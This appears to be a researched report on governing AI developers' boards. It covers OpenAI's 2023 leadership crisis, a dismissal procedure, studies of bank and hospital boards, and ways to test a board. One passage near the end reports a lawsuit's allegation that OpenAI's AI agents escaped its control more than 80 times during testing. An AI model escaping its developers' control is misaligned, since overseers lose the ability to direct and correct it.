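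| Altman misreported the view of Jason Kwon, a senior lawyer, on whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed a safety review | Murati and her screenshots | Kwon, and the records of the review |
| Altman retaliated against Murati for her criticism | Murati and her screenshots | Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings |
| Altman told Sutskever and the research director, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run | First-hand | Pachocki |

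A lawyer could have conducted four two-hour interviews in about a day. Sutskever said in the deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

Murati testified in 2026 that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also testified that Altman and Kwon had given her different accounts of a model's safety review, so she made sure the review took place. Her testimony provided first-hand evidence for much of the memo, but it isn't independent corroboration because she was the memo's main source.

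Murati wrote a list of complaints in September 2022 and apparently gave it to Altman. It is better evidence because it dates from more than a year before the dismissal. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the list describes constant panic, shifting priorities and concerns that reached her through other people. These are criticisms of Altman's management and do not amount to an accusation of lying.

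### From dismissal to reinstatement

| Date in November 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16 | Four directors sign a document that dismisses Altman and makes Murati interim chief executive |
| Friday 17 | The board announces the decision and removes Brockman as chair; Brockman, Pachocki and two others leave the company |
| Weekend of 18–19 | Directors briefly discuss a merger with Anthropic; the board issues a second statement standing by its decision |
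| Night of 19–20 | The board chooses Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati |
| Monday 20 | Sutskever signs a staff letter calling for the board to resign |
| Tuesday 21 | The board agrees to rehire Altman and Brockman |

The board's public reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. The board gave no example. The directors also predicted a seamless transition and said Brockman would stay at the company, but he left that day, as SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported.

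Murati turned out not to support the decision. According to Toner, she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" it. Toner thought Murati could have done that herself by telling staff how much her concerns had contributed to the decision. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner testified, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati exchanged 78 text messages with Altman in 14 hours, mostly about whether he could return, and was the first to sign the staff letter.

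Toner's criticism is understandable, but the board had put Murati in a very awkward position. She had supplied most of the evidence and then received the job, so explaining frankly could have looked like admitting that she had plotted to get it. McCauley testified that directors were hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

More than 750 employees eventually signed the letter, threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had offered jobs to the entire staff. Altman testified that one condition of his return was a stable new board that "would work with me" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

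Sutskever gave the only detailed account of the merger talks with Anthropic. By his account, they took place the day after the directors dismissed the chief executive. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. He recalled that he opposed a merger, that the other directors were more supportive, and that the talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

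### Did the board have the power, the grounds and a plan?

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under a settlement that met Altman's condition, so the review their committee commissioned should be treated with some caution. However, Sutskever saw no reason to doubt their independence, and the published findings do not entirely favour Altman.

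WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" to dismiss a chief executive. Taylor added that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

The grounds for Altman's dismissal are more disputed. WilmerHale concluded that the board's statement had described its reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A board may dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, so this conclusion leaves open whether a reasonable board could have removed him. WilmerHale attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development, finances, or OpenAI's statements to its investors, customers or partners.

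Toner and McCauley told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). Their central complaint was that Altman had misled the board, which is compatible with most of what WilmerHale found, since the review confirmed that the board no longer trusted him. The disagreement is about who was at fault. Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported. The later board unanimously backed him and Brockman as the right leaders.

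Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, whom they had paid at least $300,000. He testified that a nonprofit's board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. His criticism of Altman depended on assumptions that the lawyers asked him to make. One was that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, which is hard to reconcile with Murati's testimony that she made sure the review took place.

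The trial did not settle any of this, because on 18 May 2026 the judge dismissed Musk's claims for being filed too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). His request for Altman's removal failed with the rest of the case. Musk promised to appeal, but it is unclear whether he has. His company xAI has brought an appeal against OpenAI, but in a separate dispute over trade secrets, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

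On balance, the directors had reasonable grounds for losing confidence in Altman, because part-time directors cannot oversee a company through a chief executive they don't believe. But they had not tested the specific accusations well enough to persuade anyone else.

The directors were also badly unprepared. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. That fits poorly with the "deliberative review process" in their announcement. They did not expect to destabilise the company. Sutskever had assumed that employees would not "feel strongly either way". He avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire the staff.

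### Why legal power was not enough

OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but could not make the staff work for his replacement. If the staff had left, OpenAI would have kept its models and contracts but lost the people who knew how to develop the models. The staff's threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had the computers and the money to employ them.

Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, because a nonprofit exists to serve its purpose and may sometimes do that best by closing. But Fortune (2023) reported that Toner's stated aim had been to strengthen OpenAI. A collapse in November 2023 would also have done little for the mission, because the same people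 would probably have continued the same work under Altman at Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing them.

Many employees owned shares that could lose their value if OpenAI collapsed, while the independent directors owned none. This protected the directors' judgement but made it easier for staff to believe that they didn't care what happened to the company. Sutskever testified that he finally signed the staff letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

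Employees can still resign under OpenAI's later structure, in which its Foundation appoints the company's directors. Altman now runs both the Foundation and the company. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he could dismiss himself, Altman eventually answered, "I have no present intent of doing so."

### A procedure for next time

Suppose two senior employees tell a developer's five independent directors that the chief executive is misleading the board. The directors could proceed in stages, involving more people only as needed.

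| Stage | What the board does | People who know by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Secure the evidence | The independent directors hire their own lawyer, who stores copies outside the company's systems | 9: five directors, two lawyers and the two employees |
| 2. Test it | The lawyers separate first-hand from second-hand claims and check them against board papers and other records | 9 |
| 3. Find a successor | An interim chief executive reads the evidence and agrees in writing to serve and to defend the decision | 10 |
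| 4. Act | The board puts the chief executive on paid leave and hands over the allegations in writing | Everyone, within hours |
| 5. Finish the inquiry | The lawyers interview the remaining witnesses, the chief executive replies, and the board decides within 30 days | Everyone |

Paid leave is the main difference from what OpenAI's board did. If the lawyers question witnesses who work closely with the chief executive, there is a high risk that the chief executive will hear about it. Once the leave begins, the interviews no longer have to be secret. Employees may also accept an inquiry more readily than a decision that nobody will explain. But the leave gives a popular chief executive up to 30 days to organise a campaign. If the first two stages produce clear proof of serious misconduct, the board should hear the chief executive's answer that day and decide at once.

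The board's lawyer should have no other work from the company. WilmerHale interviewed advisers to OpenAI's old board, so those directors had some help, but the published summary does not identify the advisers. A good lawyer would have asked who had seen each event and objected to the use of a disappearing email, which makes a leak less likely but the evidence harder to preserve.

The successor should not be a main witness. The board should ask that person directly what they will tell the staff, and what they will do if half the executives threaten to resign. Someone who will serve only if others accept the decision has not really agreed to serve. The board should also have a second candidate ready, because replacing an interim leader within days makes it look as if it has lost control. In their letter, OpenAI staff specifically complained about the replacement of Murati.

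The public statement should include at least one example that the board can prove, and should rule out explanations the board knows to be wrong. OpenAI's directors, for example, could have said in their announcement that the decision was not about the company's finances or a dangerous product. The lawyer should check the statement for defamation risk. If the board can't publish an example, it should at least be able to show one in confidence to senior staff and the largest funder.

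The board should make its calls in a fixed order on a single morning:

1. 8:00: the chair and the lawyer tell the chief executive in person.
2. 8:15: the chair tells any remaining directors, and the nonprofit or trust that controls the company.
3. 8:30: the interim chief executive and two directors meet the senior executives and take questions.
4. 9:00: the chair calls the largest investor and the main supplier of computing, while the interim chief executive prepares for the staff meeting.
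5. 9:30: the interim chief executive addresses all staff and confirms that their pay and shares will not change.
6. 10:00: the board publishes its statement.

At a listed company, securities law restricts telling selected investors before the public, so an investor told early would have to agree to keep the news confidential and not trade. Without that agreement, the call to the investor should come after the public statement.

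### When secrecy and preparation conflict

OpenAI's directors had a reason to plan Altman's dismissal in secret. They had no votes to spare, so they could have lost their majority if he had learned of the plan and won over one of them. But secrecy prevented them from interviewing witnesses, finding out how the staff would react, or discussing the succession with Microsoft.

A board can reduce this conflict by preparing before it has any complaint. Every organisation needs an emergency successor in case its chief executive falls ill, so the board can ask someone to take on that role each year without suggesting that it plans a dismissal. The board can also keep its own lawyer on call and an up-to-date list of people to phone. It can adopt a rule that a chief executive leaves any meeting about their own conduct and cannot vote on it. At OpenAI, that rule would have left five directors to vote,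 so three votes would have been enough and the majority could have held even if one member had changed their mind.

An investor's power to hire away the staff is also easier to deal with in advance. When a large investor invests, the developer could ask it to promise not to make a mass job offer for several months after a change of chief executive. Competition law limits such promises. Employees could still leave individually, but they would find it harder to move together.

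Keeping a plan secret from other directors also carries a legal risk. In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), the Delaware Court of Chancery undid a board's decisions because directors had hidden their plan from a chief executive who had enough votes as a stockholder to stop it. If the chief executive or founders control the stockholder vote, the board should therefore ask its lawyer what notice it has to give before it plans a surprise dismissal.

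Even a well-prepared board might have lost to Altman, given his support among staff and at Microsoft. A board that expects to lose could instead require an independent chair, give directors direct access to senior staff, or make another executive responsible for safety reports. These measures need some cooperation from a chief executive whom the directors already distrust, but the directors would see first-hand whether that person accepts oversight.

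A 25-person charity can follow the same order with fewer people. Its trustees need a lawyer and an interim leader who has agreed to serve, and they need to call the main funder before the news spreads. If the charity is British, employment law usually requires a fair reason and a fair procedure, so the trustees should hear the chief executive's side before they decide.

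## Testing whether a board works

OpenAI's directors learned within five days that their power to dismiss the chief executive was weaker than it looked. Most boards never face such a clear test. A board can go years without a crisis because it oversees management well, because management needs little oversight, or because nobody has noticed the problems yet. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by comparing many boards, mostly at banks, hospitals and listed companies.

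### What studies of other boards found

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the country's banking assets in 2007. They scored each group's risk management every year from 1994 to 2009. Four of the score's six components concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid staff, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent directors had experience in finance, and whether it met more often than average.

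They then measured "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year. It averaged 4.7% across the sample. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between banks) had 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk the next year, depending on the method. This is a modest difference, equivalent to an average fall of 4.1% to 4.4% on the worst days instead of 4.7%. Banks with stronger risk management in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the financial crisis.

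The best-known evidence on hospital boards is *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care* (2010), a survey of more than 700 board chairs by Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein. Fewer than half of the chairs put quality of care among their board's top two priorities. Boards paid more attention to quality at hospitals that scored well on published measures of care than at hospitals that scored badly. But good hospitals may simply collect better data and attract trustees who want to discuss it.

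Studies of board independence are less encouraging. In 1998 Dan Dalton, Catherine Daily and colleagues pooled 54 studies and found almost no relationship between board composition and companies' financial performance. Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black reached a similar conclusion in 2002 from data on more than 900 large American companies. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but there was no sign that this helped. At an AI developer, an independent director may be most valuable for accepting a lower profit, so these results don't show that independence is useless there.

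### Why cause is hard to establish

A cautious bank might make safer loans and also appoint a powerful chief risk officer, without the officer causing the safer loans. Ellul and Yerramilli addressed this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any permanent culture. A bank that became more cautious could still have cut its risks and strengthened its controls at the same time, but their further tests suggested that such changes in caution could not explain the whole result.

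Their data also suggest that culture matters a lot. In the decade after the Russian financial crisis of 1998, the banks that suffered most in it had weaker risk management than other banks and did not improve it any faster.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test. It required listed American banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It first compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, then compared banks just above each threshold with similar banks just below it.

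Neither comparison showed that a risk committee reduced risk. The first gave weak evidence that a chief risk officer increased it, and the second found no effect. Risk fell after the law passed, but the new committees and officers did not explain the fall. Other new banking rules could have hidden a small effect, and the result applies mainly to banks near the thresholds. Still, this is stronger evidence about cause than the earlier study provided, because the law required the changes rather than leaving the choice to the banks.

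The two bank studies conflict less than they seem to, because Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether having a committee or an officer made a difference, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how senior and well paid the officer was. A bank can appoint an officer to satisfy its supervisor and then ignore that officer. An AI developer that creates a safety committee because an agreement requires one should therefore expect little benefit from merely having it.

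Nobody could repeat these studies on AI developers any time soon. Suppose a good board halves a developer's chance of a serious incident from 10% a year to 5%. A conventional statistical test would need about 435 years of experience from developers with good boards, and another 435 years from developers without them, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten developers, the study would take 87 years. A board that wants to know sooner whether it works has to examine how it makes decisions.

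### Five ways to examine a board

| Test | Who judges | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The directors | Reveals frustrations that directors share | Weak boards may think they are good |
| External board review | A reviewer the company hires | Observes how directors question management | The reviewer may want to be hired again |
| Procedural check | An outside reviewer | Establishes whether required steps happened | A bad decision can follow every step |
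| Public mission report | The company | Puts claims on record for others to check | The company chooses what to include |
| Outside rating | Campaigners or academics | Compares developers | Raters see mostly public information |

Self-assessment costs little, and most boards that do it use a questionnaire. The answers need checking. In the hospital survey, 58% of chairs of hospitals with poor quality scores rated their hospital's performance as better than typical, and none rated it as worse.

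An external reviewer can read the papers, interview directors and sit in on meetings. The reviewer may notice, for example, that nobody questioned a test report, which a questionnaire would not reveal. Under the UK Code, boards should have a review every year, and those of the 350 largest listed companies should have an external one at least every three years. The annual report must name the external reviewer, disclose any other connection with the company and describe what changed as a result of the review. But the chair usually helps choose the reviewer, and a reviewer who is not tactful may not be hired again.

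An AI developer can reduce that problem by letting someone else choose the reviewer. At Anthropic, this could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, it could be Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board. Whoever chooses should receive the full report, and the reviewer should be able to follow a safety evaluation.

Anthropic commits to commissioning an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the main procedures in its safety policy. The review explicitly excludes whether the results were good. For example, a reviewer could establish that the board received every risk report, but would not judge whether Anthropic should have released the model. The test is narrow but useful, because missed steps are easy to prove and the company would find it hard to excuse them. The policy doesn't specify who will receive the findings,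 and the simplest improvement would be to send them to the trust and publish a summary.

Anthropic's risk reports come closer to testing judgement. In each one, the company has to discuss whether its decisions to start using powerful models internally since the previous report still seem reasonable in light of new information. Anthropic also publishes safety goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and promises to grade its progress openly. In both cases the company assesses itself, but it has to do so in writing, where employees and outsiders can object.

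Outside ratings are most useful for comparing companies. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on areas including governance and accountability. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above C+ overall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores how much companies disclose, and its latest edition focuses more on the companies' own practices. The developer xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14 points.

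Both ratings depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. A passive board with detailed published policies could outscore an effective board that discloses little. Such ratings are more useful for identifying companies that disclose almost nothing than for ranking the boards of those that disclose a lot.

Watchdogs can also check whether a developer has kept a particular promise. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a campaign group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it breaches the framework it has published. That makes promises matter more but also gives developers a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain calls the framework that OpenAI wrote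 for this law a watered-down version of its main one. For example, the main framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

### OpenAI's 20 commitments

The most detailed public test of an AI board so far is a scorecard that Not For Private Gain published in September 2026. In it, people from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the campaign group Encode rated OpenAI's compliance with each of the 20 commitments in its 2025 settlement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

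| Rating in September | Number | Commitments | Can the public check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; Foundation control; a shared, unchanged mission; publishing the OpenAI Charter; safety committee's power to halt releases | Yes |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation directors' duties; charitable assets; approval of major changes; safety committee's contract; its chair's access to meetings; meetings with the attorneys general; advance notices; directors' training | Not fully |
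| Partly compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others | Yes, though people disagree about how much is enough |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission in safety decisions; staff and resources for the Foundation; an independent majority | Not fully |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict policies and independent committees | No |
| Undecided | 2 | A second director who sits only on the Foundation's board; yearly mission reports | Yes |

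An outsider cannot fully verify 12 of the 20 commitments: the eight presumed compliant, the three potentially noncompliant and the uncertain one. The public can confirm that Kolter chairs the safety committee, for example, but not that he receives the papers he is entitled to. Five commitments are rated "compliant", but the evidence for one of them, that the safety committee uses its power to delay models, emerged by chance in Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

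The authors opposed the restructuring. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission", but also a substantial improvement on the original plan. Their opposition doesn't seem to have made their ratings harsh, since they gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt on eight commitments. Their rating on independence is the least well supported. They concede that OpenAI passes if "independent" only means not working for the company, and the settlement lets the company's board judge the directors' other ties.

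Some of the "compliant" ratings reveal little about the board. OpenAI has kept its promise to publish its Charter, a statement of principles, by keeping it on its website. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. This commitment isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it would carry out the commitment. A board that took it seriously could decide in advance who would judge whether a rival was close, and on what evidence.

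OpenAI could settle many of the open ratings by publishing the safety committee's contract, the agreement on staff and resources, the membership of the company's board committees and its reasons for calling each director independent. But those documents would not show whether directors considered only the mission when making safety decisions.

The attorneys general can see more than the public. Under its memorandum with OpenAI, the California Attorney General should have a copy of the safety committee's contract, and OpenAI's senior managers must be available for quarterly meetings. However, California sued both the Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages.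 The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing but would not give details of every incident.

According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed reports, and that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem. No court has ruled on the allegations. If they are true, "presumed compliant" looks too generous for the commitment on meetings, which includes giving the attorney general timely information. But a subpoena is a separate process, so OpenAI could have kept that commitment while resisting the investigation.

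The lawsuit could also produce evidence on whether OpenAI considers only its mission in safety decisions. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Proving this would probably require internal messages and perhaps board minutes, which campaigners cannot demand.

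### The missing mission report

Christiano's appointment on 9 September resolved one of the two undecided commitments, at least under Delaware's wording. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement but criticises OpenAI for doing the bare minimum.

The other undecided commitment is OpenAI's promise to publish "fully public reports at least annually" that demonstrate progress toward its mission. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, and OpenAI had apparently not published a first report by early December 2026, more than five weeks after the anniversary. The memorandum gives no exact deadline, so OpenAI might argue that the report is not yet late. The attorneys general could settle the question by setting a date.

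When the report appears, readers should be cautious about its figures. The promise doesn't require the company to describe its failures, and its board decides which benefits and harms to report, as The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* points out. The Foundation's grants will be easy to count, but they show little about whether it oversees the company. The same is true of its tax filings, which record $7.6 million of grants in 2024. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, told WTOP in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) that it was equally important to know whether the product was serving humanity.

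OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 gave its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the filing for 2024 left out "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, told Fortune (2026) that without a mention of safety in the mission, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". He may overstate the legal effect, because the settlement has separate rules on safety and a disastrous model would not benefit humanity. But the omission could make the company's report on its mission less demanding, because the company could now write at length about useful products and say little about accidents.

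A good first report would state how many staff work for the safety committee, the date the committee learned of each serious incident, and every delay it requested, with the length and reason. Readers could then compare the figures from year to year. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition, in a request published by the Economic Security Project, asked Bonta to evaluate whether OpenAI's governance and its adherence to the commitments protect the Foundation's independence. He would need much the same information to do so.

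### Ten questions for any board

An external reviewer, a trust or a major funder could test a board before any lawsuit or scorecard by asking these questions and insisting on seeing a document for each answer.

| Question | Document that would answer it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| When did the board last change a management decision? | Management's original proposal and the minutes of the final decision | Nobody can find an example from the past two years |
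| How long did the last serious warning take to reach a director? | The incident log, with times | The log starts when executives heard, not when staff first noticed |
| What has management withheld from directors? | The log of withheld papers and the reading-room record | Management says "nothing", but there is no log |
| Who checked the most important safety claim? | The outside reviewer's contract and unedited report | The team that built the model did all the checking |
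| Who last stepped aside because of a conflict? | The conflict register and the minutes | The member left for the vote but joined the discussion |
| Who helps directors examine evidence? | A staff list, budget and record of directors' hours | All the help comes from management |
| When did the board last weaken a safety rule, and why? | The old and new versions, with the board's reasons | The change came just after a model broke the rule |
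| Which staff objection led to a change? | The objection and the board's dated reply | The board replies only to praise |
| Who would take over tomorrow? | The emergency successor's written agreement | The successor has never agreed to serve |
| Which past decision does the board now regret? | A review comparing its estimates with what happened | The board has never looked back |

A board that has never changed a management decision may have excellent managers, or those managers may drop weak proposals because they expect directors to object. A reviewer who asks which decisions the board has changed should therefore also ask for drafts that management withdrew or revised after a director's questions. A board that overturns decisions every month either distrusts its chief executive or is trying to do the chief executive's job.

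Whoever asks the questions should choose the examples, because management would pick ones that show the board at its best, such as a meeting at which a director asked a good question. A reviewer could select three of the past year's major decisions at random and follow each from the first proposal to the result. For a 25-person charity, one decision and half a day would be enough.

Procedures can also look better on paper than they work in practice, so a board should run drills. Twice a year, internal audit could enter a realistic false alert on a Friday night and time how long it takes to reach the committee chair. Only the head of internal audit and the committee's lawyer would know in advance. If the rule allows 24 hours and the alert reaches the chair on Tuesday, the board has found a fault without a real incident.

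The recruitment exercise with a flawed test report would also work as a drill for sitting directors. They should agree to it in advance and learn what the flaw is before the meeting ends, so that nobody makes a real decision using the report.
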